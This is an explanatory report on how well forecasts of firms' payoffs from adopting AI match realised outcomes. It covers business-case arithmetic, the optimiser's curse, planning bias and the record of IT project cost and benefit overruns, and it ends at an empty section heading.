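# How accurate are forecasts of AI adoption payoffs compared with realised firm outcomes?

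## What a payoff forecast claims and how it can be checked

A payoff forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) is an advance estimate of what a firm will gain from using it in saved staff time, lower costs or extra sales. Managers use these estimates to decide whether to buy AI tools, and investors and governments use them to plan for the consequences. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69% of firms used AI in some form. It is harder to establish whether the forecast gains follow, partly because the word "forecast" covers several quite different kinds of statement.

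### Four kinds of forecast

A business case is a document that forecasts a project's costs and benefits to win approval for it. It covers one project in one firm and estimates the result in money, and its writers usually want the project to go ahead. Governments have rules for writing business cases. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, requires officials to compare every option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. Companies have no common rules and rarely publish their business cases, so outsiders seldom see these forecasts.

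An executive's survey answer is a less precise forecast. Yotzov and colleagues asked how much AI would change sales per employee over the next three years and offered five answers, from a large fall to a large rise. They counted every "large" change (more than 5%) as 7.5% and every small one as 2.5%, which gave an average expected gain of 1.4%. The 12% of firms that expected a large gain account for 0.9 points of that average, so the result depends heavily on the assumed 7.5%. The respondents weren't seeking approval for a project, which removes one motive for exaggeration, but they also had no need to calculate the effect before answering.

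Vendors and analysts publish projections for a typical customer. Microsoft commissioned one from Forrester (2025), a research and consulting company, for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Forrester interviewed 16 managers at 12 customer organisations, surveyed 367 more decision-makers, and combined their answers into an imaginary company with 25,000 employees and $6.25 billion in revenue. It projected that this company would gain $36.8 million from Copilot over three years and spend $17.1 million on it, a return of 116%. An undated Microsoft leaflet gives a return of 457% for an imaginary company of the same size. The leaflet's figures also imply costs of about $17 million, so almost all of the difference comes from the assumed benefits. Nobody can check either return against the company's accounts, because the company is imaginary.

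Economists forecast AI's payoff for whole countries, often by estimating how much of the economy's work AI can do and how much it saves on each task. Yotzov and colleagues cite two very different results. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP, the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimate that generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour), also over ten years. The gap reflects both disagreement about AI and the use of different productivity measures.

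### The arithmetic of a business case

For example, a firm might have 1,000 office staff who each cost it $100,000 a year, for a total payroll of $100 million. It plans to give them an AI assistant and forecasts that the assistant will save 5% of their time, worth $5 million a year. Licences cost $0.5 million a year, the roll-out costs $3 million upfront, and the forecast covers five years of use.

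Adding up those sums as they stand would treat a dollar in year five as equal to a dollar today. Firms therefore discount later amounts, here by 10% a year, and add up the results to get the net present value (NPV):

NPV = −I + Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over years t = 1 to T

I is the initial cost, Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefit and the running cost in year t, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years. In millions of dollars:

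| Year | Benefit | Cost | Net | Discount factor | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 1.000 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.909 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.826 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.751 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.683 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.621 | 2.8 |
| Total | 25.0 | 5.5 | 19.5 | | 14.1 |

The NPV is $14.1 million. Most business cases also report return on investment (ROI) and the payback period. ROI is the net gain divided by the cost. The costs have a present value of $4.9 million, so the ROI is about 290%. Without discounting it would be 355%, which is one reason to ask how a vendor calculated its percentage. The payback period is the time the project takes to earn back its initial cost. Here it is $3 million divided by $4.5 million a year, or eight months. Payback ignores everything that happens afterwards and assumes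 that the full benefit starts on the first day, although gains from a new technology often arrive late.

The most useful number for judging such a forecast is the share of the benefit that the firm can afford to lose. The five years of benefits are worth $18.95 million in present value and the costs $4.90 million. If a share s of the forecast benefit arrives,

NPV = 18.95 × s − 4.90

and the project breaks even when s is 4.90 / 18.95, or about 26%. HM Treasury calls a threshold of this kind a switching value and asks officials to calculate it for the option they recommend. Here it corresponds to saving 1.3% of staff time, about half an hour in a 40-hour week, where the firm forecast two hours. If half the benefit arrives, the NPV drops to $4.6 million, a loss of two thirds. The discount rate matters much less. At 3.5%, the rate HM Treasury sets for most public projects, the NPV would be $17.3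 million.

The forecast of 5% is close to Forrester's assumption for Copilot, which was that each user would save nine hours a month, or about 5% of a 2,080-hour working year. But Forrester counted only half of those hours as a gain to the company, reasoning that staff do not turn every free minute into useful work. The nine hours came from its interviews and survey, while the 50% is a standard assumption of its method. The example firm counts the whole 5%, which amounts to assuming complete pass-through (the share of the time saved that becomes extra output or lower cost). Forrester's hypothetical company also has less margin for error, because it needs 46% of its forecast benefit to break even. One reason is that it spends more on staff time for training and finding uses for the tool ($6.9 million) than on licences ($5.7 million).

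### More productive, no more profitable

Suppose the staff do use the hours well, and the firm produces about 5% more with the same people. Its labour productivity has risen by about 5%. That figure takes no account of what the firm paid for the software. TFP does, because, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, it compares output with a broader combination of inputs, which can include capital, energy, materials and services as well as hours. In its simplest form:

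TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of costs × labour growth) − (capital's share of costs × capital growth)

If a firm's output grows 3% while its workforce stays the same and its capital grows 4%, and capital makes up 30% of its costs, then the extra capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and TFP has grown 1.8%. Labour productivity has grown the full 3%. TFP growth is the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain. Better management, larger scale and more skilled staff all raise it, so a rise after a firm adopts AI is not necessarily caused by AI.

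Surveys tend to use sales per employee as a rough measure of labour productivity, because executives know their firm's sales and headcount. But a firm that outsources its payroll department immediately raises its sales per employee without becoming more productive.

Higher output does not necessarily bring higher profit. In *The Three Faces of IT Value*, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) examined the computer spending of 367 large American firms between 1988 and 1992. An extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 87 cents more output a year, roughly ten times the figure for other capital. Yet firms with more computers earned no higher return on their assets or equity. Hitt and Brynjolfsson favour the explanation that, because any firm could buy computers, competition passed the savings on to customers through lower prices.

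They also doubted their own profit test. If their productivity estimate was right, computers should have raised return on assets by about 0.7 points, which is less than the test's margin of error. The data therefore cannot distinguish a modest gain in profit from none.

The same thing could happen to the firm with 1,000 office staff. If all its competitors buy the same assistant and save the same 5%, prices may fall until profits are back where they started. The accounts would then show no payoff, but the project could still have been worth $14.1 million, because without it the firm would have faced the lower prices with its old costs. A finance director who compared profits before and after the purchase would therefore call the forecast wrong, even if it correctly predicted how much better off the firm would be than if it had not bought the assistant.

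### What a fair check needs

A realised benefit is the gain a project caused, measured against what would have happened without it. Measuring it starts with a baseline, which records the firm's forecast and its performance before the project began. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public works such as railways, dams and bridges. It takes the estimate that stood when the authorities decided to build, and uses only documentary evidence because people misremember what they predicted. A company that checks its AI project against a forecast it revised halfway through will make the result look better than it was.

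The second requirement is a comparison with similar firms that did not adopt. Suppose output per employee at the example firm rises 6% over the period, and at comparable firms without AI it rises 4%. The realised benefit is the difference:

(adopter after − adopter before) − (non-adopter after − non-adopter before) = 2%

The realised gain is worth $2 million a year, or 40% of the forecast. The project was still profitable, with an NPV of $2.7 million.

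Similar firms that don't use AI are hard to find. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would attribute to AI advantages those firms already had. With 69% of firms using AI, there are also fewer non-users to compare. For a whole economy, there is no comparable economy without AI, so economists have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without it.

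The forecast and the outcome must also come from the same firm. A vendor's projection and a survey average describe different companies, which may have used different tools for different work. The surveys that Yotzov and colleagues draw on follow the same firms over time. Each quarter, executives forecast their own firm's sales growth for the coming year, and a year later the researchers compare the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts correspond closely to the results, and the researchers take this as grounds for trusting the same executives on AI. This support is weaker than it looks, because firms record their sales but not how much of them is due to AI, so the executives have never had their estimates of AI's contribution corrected.

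The forecast and the outcome also have to use the same measure. A forecast of hours saved, for example, has to be checked against hours saved, not profit. In many disputes about whether AI "works", people compare a forecast of one measure with a result for another.

Finally, a forecast can be checked only after its period has ended. The executives' 1.4% covers the three years to about the start of 2029. The 0.29% gain they reported covers the previous three years, so it can't be used to check that forecast. By the time a five-year forecast period ends, the firm may have replaced the technology. Flyvbjerg and Bester used benefits in the first year of operation, the convention in their field because records covering a project's whole life hardly exist. For a technology whose gains build up slowly, a first-year check would understate the payoff.

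### Keeping score

Three common scores compare forecasts with outcomes. The average error is the mean of outcome minus forecast. The realisation ratio is the realised benefit divided by the forecast benefit, and one minus that ratio is the benefit shortfall, the share of the forecast benefit that was not realised. The third score is the share of forecasts that the outcome met or exceeded.

These measures can disagree. For example, three projects might each have a forecast benefit of $5 million a year and deliver $1 million, $4 million and $10 million. The average error is zero and the average ratio is exactly 1, so the forecasts look perfect, but only one project in three met its forecast. With costs like the example firm's, the first project would lose money, because it delivered 20% of its forecast benefit and needed 26% to break even. If the signs of the errors are ignored, the average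 miss is $3.3 million, which is a better guide to how far to trust the next forecast.

The average ratio of actual to forecast benefits across Flyvbjerg and Bester's projects was 0.94, which is close to accurate, but results varied widely. The ratio was 0.66 for rail, meaning that about a third of the forecast passengers never came, and 0.42 for rapid bus lines, while one German light-rail line beat its benefit forecast by 158%. In 80% of projects, benefits did not exceed the forecast by enough to make up for the cost overrun. The true record is probably worse, because owners of failed projects often withhold the data, and only 327 of the 2,062 projects had figures for both costs and benefits. Companies have at least as much reason to withhold data on failed AI projects.

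Some forecasts come as a range, which can be tested by how often the outcome falls inside it. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors matched the forecasts of American factory managers with census records for the same plants. The managers predicted their plants' results better than statistical models built on past data did. However, actual sales growth fell outside the ranges they gave far more often than they had allowed for.

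## Why approved projects tend to return less than forecast

Approved projects often deliver less than their business cases forecast, and there are three main explanations. Forecasters may have been sincerely over-optimistic, they may have exaggerated on purpose, or the firm may have picked the projects whose forecasts happened to be too high. Penalties for missed targets may discourage exaggeration, but they do little about sincere over-optimism, and selection still favours projects with overestimated returns even if every forecaster is honest and right on average.

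### Honest over-optimism

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, even when one knows that most similar tasks have overrun. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their theses. They made these predictions towards the end of the year, when they already knew a good deal about the work. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% finished late.

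In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which a forecaster treats the project as unique, works through the plan, and ignores how similar projects turned out. A plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step looks likely to. For example, if ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

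Kahneman's example is a team writing a school curriculum in Israel in 1976. The members estimated they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert in curriculum development, how other teams at the same stage had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this but had not used it in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

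A plan's figures also act as an anchor, a starting number from which people adjust too little. In one experiment, researchers gave experienced estate agents different asking prices for the same house, up to 11% above or below the real one. After inspecting the house, agents who had been given higher asking prices valued it higher, although the agents insisted that they had ignored the asking price. A manager who starts from the plan's savings figure and reduces it for safety is likely to reduce it too little.

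The inside view, which forecasts a project from its own details, is more dangerous with new technology because there are few earlier projects to learn from. The Rand Corporation studied 44 pioneer chemical plants built by companies such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half were producing less than 75% of their planned output, and a quarter were producing less than 50%.

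A firm can correct an optimistic forecast as results come in, if its managers are willing to. *Performers, trackers, lemmings and the lost* (Kutsch, Maylor and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of this by researchers at Cranfield School of Management in England. Twenty-eight teams of six business students planned and ran a simulated project to build a warehouse for a fixed price. The researchers tried to remove every source of error except psychology. Tutors coached the teams and checked their planning, all the teams had the same detailed information days in advance, and nobody had to win a sponsor's approval. Prices and delivery times were fixed, so only the pace of the work could vary. In each of about 20 rounds, which lasted 15 minutes, the teams made their decisions, submitted a profit forecast and received a progress report.

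On average, the teams forecast a profit of £97,000 and made less than £25,000. Only seven beat their forecast or came within 20% of it, and the teams with the highest forecasts did not earn more than the others. Another seven lowered their forecasts as the reports came in, but never by enough. Eleven barely changed theirs until late, then cut them sharply. The last three stopped submitting forecasts once they realised how far they would miss, and all three lost money. In interviews between rounds, many teams cited the detail of their spreadsheets as a reason for confidence and played down delays that would disrupt the rest of the schedule.

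This is good evidence that a large shortfall can arise without any intent to deceive, and that feedback does not reliably correct it. The size of the gap is less informative, because at a fixed price every extra pound of cost comes out of profit, so a moderate error about costs becomes a large error about profit. The participants were students on a one-day exercise, and a team that drafted several plans and chose the most profitable-looking one would also have tended to fall short of its forecast for statistical reasons. The researchers did not tell the teams that earlier groups had averaged a profit of about £10,000, so the experiment does not show whether that figure would have made them more realistic.

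### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means knowingly overstating benefits or understating costs to get a project approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, its best-known proponent through his work on public projects, explains it as a principal-agent problem, in which whoever pays for the project (the principal) depends on information from someone who wants it to go ahead (the agent). The temptation grows when the agent knows much more than the principal, will have moved on before the results arrive, or shares responsibility with so many people that nobody has to answer for a failure. A department head who asks for an AI budget may be in all three positions.

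The most direct evidence that forecasts are skewed to win funding comes from interviews with planners. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar et al., 2018) cites interviews by the American transport scholar Martin Wachs. One planner told Wachs that he had repeatedly raised a passenger forecast and cut a cost forecast because a local politician wanted to win a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the planner's staff for the forecasts. In later British interviews, a planner said that "you know that the budget is too low" but that it is hard to tell politicians this because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

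Comparing rail with road supports this account. Rail projects typically compete with one another for grants, while road money tends to come in blocks that individual projects do not have to compete for. Rail planners overestimated passenger numbers by about 100% on average, while road planners showed no such bias. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, respondents named deliberate slanting as a main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But road planners also get more practice, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

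Flyvbjerg's other argument is that if the errors were honest, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low. He and his colleagues tested this on transport costs and found far more underestimates than chance would produce. In *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, a critical comment on the theory, Osland and Strand (2010) identify this one-sidedness as one of the two patterns that support it.

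Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics from construction research, attribute the overruns to complexity and changes in what a project includes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that such changes happen in project after project, so a competent estimate would allow for them. That is a fair argument for bias, but it doesn't establish lying, because a planner taking the inside view would also leave out such changes. The interviews show that some planners lie, but not how many, because nobody knows how typical the interviewed planners are.

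Swedish records suggest another reason why honest forecasts can be too optimistic. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) found that the final costs of 276 transport projects were on average only 4% above the estimates at the final go-ahead. Before then, estimates had risen by almost 60% on average between a project's entry into the national plan and the point at which it was ready to start. Yet for half of the projects the increase was 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero. The early estimates seem to describe the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go badly wrong. A planner who honestly gives the most likely figure will therefore tend to underestimate the average.

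Eliasson works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which prepares these estimates, and his data cover costs, not benefits. His main concern is that the Swedish government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so the rough early estimate in effect decides whether the project goes ahead. This also rewards outsiders who misrepresent a project early on. A company has the same problem if it commits to a system after a small trial and then treats every later review as a formality.

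### Selection and the optimiser's curse

Even a company with unbiased forecasters should expect disappointment if it chooses the projects with the highest estimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose that ten projects all have the same true value, m. Analysts estimate each one with an independent error that averages zero and follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, a measure of the typical size of the error. Taken together, the ten estimates are about right. But the firm chooses the highest, which is simply the one with the largest error:

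highest estimate = m + s × (largest of ten standard normal errors)

The project will deliver m, so the expected disappointment is s times the average value of that largest error. To find this average, let φ(z) be the standard normal density and Φ(z) the probability that an error falls below z. Any of the ten errors could be the largest, and the other nine must then lie below it, so the largest has the density 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹. Its average is

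∫ z × 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54

The expected disappointment is therefore about 1.54 s. If each project is really worth $5 million a year and s is $2 million, the winning estimate will average about $8.1 million, and the project will return 38% less than that. The multiple of s rises with the number of candidates, from 0.56 for two to 0.85 for three and 2.04 for thirty.

The curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the expected disappointment with three options falls from 0.85 s when they are equally good to 0.54 s when their true values are one s apart, and to 0.21 s when they are two s apart. The 2006 article gave 0.22 s and 0.05 s for the last two cases because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than they first reported.

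Auctions show a similar effect, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

The problem also occurs inside companies that measure carefully. Meta tests product changes in randomised experiments and launches the ones that appear to work. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the experiments chosen for launch often overstate the effect, which makes projections of impact too optimistic, especially when the data are weak. This can happen without wishful thinking or lying, because the estimates come from randomised comparisons.

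Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013, *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*) use selection to challenge Flyvbjerg's statistical argument. They prove that even if forecasts are unbiased across all candidate projects, those for approved projects will be too optimistic on average, as long as forecasts have some influence on which projects are approved. In a simulation, they took 461 proposed Swedish transport investments, treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. The benefits of the chosen projects were overestimated by about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%.

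They also show that a stricter approval threshold makes the average shortfall larger, because a project needs a more favourable forecasting error to pass. The stricter threshold can still be worthwhile, since the approved projects are also better on average. A finance director who responds to disappointing results by demanding higher forecast returns may therefore get better projects that fall even further short of their forecasts.

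### Correcting an estimate for selection

A firm can reduce the curse by moving each estimate towards the average for similar projects before it compares them. Suppose the true values of such projects spread around a mean m with variance t² (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and each estimate V is the true value plus an unrelated error with variance s². The estimates then have a variance of t² + s², of which only t² reflects real differences between projects. If both spreads are normal, the expected true value of a project with estimate V is

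m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (V − m) = aV + (1 − a)m, where a = t² / (t² + s²)

When estimates are precise, a is close to 1 and the firm can take them nearly at face value. When they are noisy, a is close to 0 and the firm should rely mostly on the average. The adjustment allows for the positive error that a high estimate probably contains, so a firm that chooses by adjusted estimates will not be disappointed on average, provided that its values for m, t and s are right.

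The example firm with 1,000 office staff forecast a benefit of $5 million a year and an NPV of $14.1 million. Assume that similar projects have delivered $2 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $1.5 million. The table gives the adjusted forecast for three levels of noise:

| Standard deviation of the forecast error ($m a year) | a | Expected benefit ($m a year) | NPV ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
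| 0.75 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The project remains worthwhile in all three cases, but it loses almost two thirds of its value with the noisiest forecast. The choice of m also matters. If similar projects had delivered nothing on average and a were 0.2, the expected benefit would be $1 million a year, less than the $1.3 million the firm needs to break even.

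New technology makes the curse worse. Forecasters have little experience of it, so s is large, and the disappointment grows in proportion. Projects with noisier forecasts are also more likely to rank first. If a firm ranks ten equally good projects, five based on familiar software and five on a new kind, and its forecast errors are three times as large for the new kind, one of the new projects will come first about 87% of the time. The firm also has few earlier projects from which to calculate m. It can use an average from a broader group, such as all software projects, as in reference class forecasting, but it then has to judge how similar the new projects are to the old ones.

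### Telling the causes apart

We can't identify the cause from the average shortfall, because deception, optimism and selection would each produce one. Comparing groups of projects is more informative. The same companies own pioneer and ordinary chemical plants and have similar reasons to exaggerate for both, yet their forecasts for ordinary plants are more accurate. This suggests that the cause is inexperience rather than deception. The comparison doesn't separate optimism from selection, however, because forecasts for pioneer plants are presumably noisier as well, which would increase the shortfall from selection.

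An investigator could detect misrepresentation by comparing what forecasters privately believe with what they submit. Wachs's planner admitted that the two differed. A firm could check for this by asking the same staff for a second, confidential forecast once the budget is secure. An immediate drop would suggest exaggeration, since sincere optimists would keep their numbers, as most of the Cranfield teams did at first.

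If selection explains the shortfall, forecasts should be accurate on average across all the candidates, including the rejected ones. Nobody can normally check this, because rejected projects have no outcomes. A firm with many small projects could approve a few by lottery and see whether their forecasts were also too high. Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs only approved projects. If selection is at work and forecast errors simply add to the true value, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turn out to be worth more. But promoters of weak projects also have the most reason to exaggerate, which would create the same pattern.

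The size of the shortfall is also a rough guide to its cause. Going by the Swedish simulations, selection alone could plausibly account for overestimates of 15% to 30%. Selection could explain rail forecasts that were 100% too high only if forecast errors were much larger or competition between projects much fiercer, so optimism or deception probably contributed there. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs, but argue that an average shortfall doesn't prove it.

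### Errors in the other direction

A review can make a technology look worse than it is if it counts only the benefits in the original business case, which includes only those its writers thought of. Suppose the example firm receives $3.5 million of the $5 million a year it forecast, and its staff also find a new use for the assistant worth $1 million. The realised benefit is 90% of the forecast, but such a review would report 70%.

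Firms also turn down good projects because nobody can prove the returns in advance. The adjustment formula raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones. If the example firm had forecast a benefit of only $1 million a year, it would have rejected the project because it seemed unable to break even. With m at $2 million and a at 0.5, the expected benefit is $1.5 million a year, and the project is worth about $0.8 million.

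Kahneman and Lovallo also describe how managers become too cautious when they judge each risk in isolation. For example, a manager might refuse a project with a 60% chance of gaining $2 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. A company that took on ten such projects, with independent results, would expect to gain $8 million and would have only about a 5% chance of losing money overall. Managers who answer only for their own project may still refuse, so reviews of past investments include the projects that disappointed but not the good ones that the firm rejected.

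## How earlier IT projects did against their business cases

Companies have approved information technology (IT) projects based on business cases for decades, so there is a long record against which to judge forecasts about AI. The evidence on costs covers thousands of projects, but there is much less evidence on benefits, which decide whether most AI business cases succeed.

### Costs

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half belonged to US federal agencies, which released their records under freedom of information law. For the other half, the researchers approached 367 firms, and 29 shared their data, including consultancies that supplied figures for many clients. For 4,677 projects, the researchers could compare the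 actual cost with the estimate in the final business case.

The median project cost what its business case had forecast, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority went far over budget. The average was 1.4 times the estimate in the private sector and 2.1 times in the public sector. The worst overrun was on a small piece of workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

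The large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under the bell curve. For the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve implies that

P(cost more than x times the estimate) = (2 / x)^1.3

About 41% of these projects would therefore cost more than four times their estimate, and 12% more than ten times. Based on the curve, their average cost is 8.7 times the estimate. They make up about one project in nine but account for half of the overall average of 1.8 times the estimate.

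The main curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fit to IT project overruns has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so one more extreme overrun can noticeably shift the average of even a large sample. They write that nobody can calculate an average overrun for IT projects, but that is true only within a range of very large overruns, where the fitted curve falls so slowly that its mean is infinite. The main curve's infinite variance may be one reason why published averages differ so much. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average overrun of only 27% in 1,471 projects. One in six of those projects overran by 200% on average, which adds 33 points to the overall figure, so the others must have averaged about 8% under budget.

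*Overspend?* (2013) reports a similar pattern for public-sector IT. The typical project kept to its budget but took 24% longer than planned, while 18% of projects went out of control, with a typical overrun of 130%. Another group of "starved" projects spent 75% less than their budgets, which isn't necessarily a good result because a project can underspend by delivering very little.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns come from the connections between parts of a system, because a fault in one part forces changes in others. They simulated a project of 300 components, each costing one unit. About half the components had no links to others, and one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a randomly chosen component overran by up to 280 units and passed the same overrun to every component that depended on it. Like the real overruns, the simulated ones followed a power law,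 with a similar slope. But the researchers built the model with a few heavily connected components, whose overruns were bound to spread, so the result shows only that the explanation is possible.

As with public works, actual results are probably worse than those in the sample, because firms with poor results are less likely to share them. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects and the cost of running a system after launch. Its estimates date from the final business case, and much of the cost increase may have happened before then, as with the Swedish transport projects.

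### The CHAOS reports

The best-known figures on IT projects are much gloomier and much less reliable. The Standish Group, an American research company, reported in 1994 that the average cost overrun was 189%, and government reports and academic studies repeated the number for years. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken identified three incompatible descriptions of the figure in Standish's own publications. One applied the 189% only to projects that finished but missed their targets, another included cancelled projects, and a third put the final cost at 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of only 89%. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's published breakdown, they also got about 89%. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 had put the average overrun at 33% or 34%.

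Standish refused to explain its method, saying that this would amount to giving its business away. According to a later edition of its report, the company had asked IT executives to "share failure stories", so the projects in the survey were probably worse than usual. The reported overrun then fell to 142% in 1996 and 69% in 1998, an implausibly fast improvement for a whole industry. InfoQ, a software news site, reports that Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was worried enough by the 1996 results to hold them back while his staff investigated.

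Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a review that excused a project's 146% overrun because it was smaller than the inflated industry average.

Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, two Dutch researchers, objected in 2010 to Standish's definition of success. Standish counts a project as successful if it finishes on time, on budget and with all its planned features, so overestimating cost or time never counts against the forecaster. Suppose one firm's cost estimates are always within 5% of the outcome but are too low half the time. A rival doubles all its estimates. Judged on cost, the accurate firm succeeds in half of its projects and the rival in nearly all of them, although the rival's forecasts are a worse guide to what to build.

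Other surveys report milder results. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found that 60% to 80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, with an average overrun of 30% to 40%. The results of these older surveys are themselves uncertain. For a 1984 survey of 23 organisations, Jørgensen and Moløkken give an average cost overrun of 34%, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues give 66.7%.

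### Benefits

McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* (2012), based on joint research with the University of Oxford, compares forecasts with results for more than 5,400 IT projects. It reports that projects with initial budgets above $15 million ran 45% over budget and 7% over schedule on average, and delivered 56% less value than predicted. That shortfall is far larger than the 6% Flyvbjerg and Bester found for public works.

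McKinsey's article doesn't explain how the researchers measured value or how many of the projects had any record of benefits. McKinsey's breakdown by project type raises further doubts. Gainesville Biz Report's *McKinsey & Company*, a summary of the results, gives an average benefit shortfall of 17% for software projects and 133% for other IT projects. Unless McKinsey used an unusual definition, a shortfall above 100% would mean the average non-software project left its owner worse off even before counting its cost. Statista's *Average benefits shortfall of large information technology (IT) projects* also gives 17% for software, but describes it as the average for projects that overran their schedule.

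The averages are also inconsistent with each other. Software projects ran 66% over budget and other projects 43%, so the overall figure of 45% implies that about nine in ten projects were not software projects. The schedule figures imply nearly the same share, but the overall benefit shortfall of 56% implies that only about a third were not software projects. The benefit average therefore seems to come from a different group of projects, probably a much smaller one. The 56% is some evidence that large shortfalls occur among the most expensive IT projects, but it is a poor basis for a precise correction.

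In *Building Better Business Cases for IT Investments*, Ward, Daniel and Peppard (2007) asked more than 100 European organisations how they prepare their forecasts. Almost all (96%) require some form of business case, but 69% said they do not adequately quantify the benefits, and 38% said their approach leads them to frequently overstate benefits to get funding. Respondents were admitting to faults in their own organisations, so the true figures could well be higher.

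Ward and colleagues also divided the organisations by results. In 46% of them, more than half of the projects delivered the expected benefits and senior managers were satisfied with the value from IT. The other 54% were less successful. Coulson (2013), in the trade article *Business cases*, gives the split in the published version of the survey as 43% to 57% and treats it as a count of successful projects, but it is a count of organisations, and the survey doesn't give a success rate for projects. Frequent overstatement was more common among the less successful organisations, more than half of which admitted to it, compared with 20% of the more successful ones. The difference is partly arithmetic, because an organisation that inflates its forecasts will miss more of them even if its projects are just as good.

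The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) cites earlier findings by Britain's public spending auditors that most major government projects had failed to deliver the expected benefits within the original time and cost. This is a strict test, since a project that delivered every expected benefit a month late would fail it. Half of the auditors' then-recent reports on major projects had mentioned problems with estimates.

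Their worst IT example was FiReControl, a plan to move fire services in England to a national network of control centres. The responsible department lacked the power to impose the system and did not properly consult the local fire services that would have to use it. Ministers cancelled the project in 2010, after seven years and at least £482 million of wasted spending. The project never delivered an IT system, and five of the nine new control centres were still empty in March 2013. In another case, the government promised to give police officers 10,000 mobile devices within 12 months, although earlier trials had taken around 30 months to introduce them effectively in a single force.

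The auditors picked these cases to illustrate causes of over-optimism, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. The review also includes successes, such as online tax returns, which met their usage targets on time and within budget. Companies may do somewhat better than governments. McKinsey's later article *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* reports that public-sector projects miss their targets more often than private ones and at greater cost. This is consistent with the gap in average costs that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found.

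Firms show little sign of having become better at delivering benefits. In *Practices connected to perceived client benefits of software projects*, Holgeid and Jørgensen surveyed 83 software professionals about 73 recent projects and 74 older ones, and found no statistically significant improvement. This evidence is also weak, because the respondents judged the benefits from memory.

### Why firms rarely measure benefits

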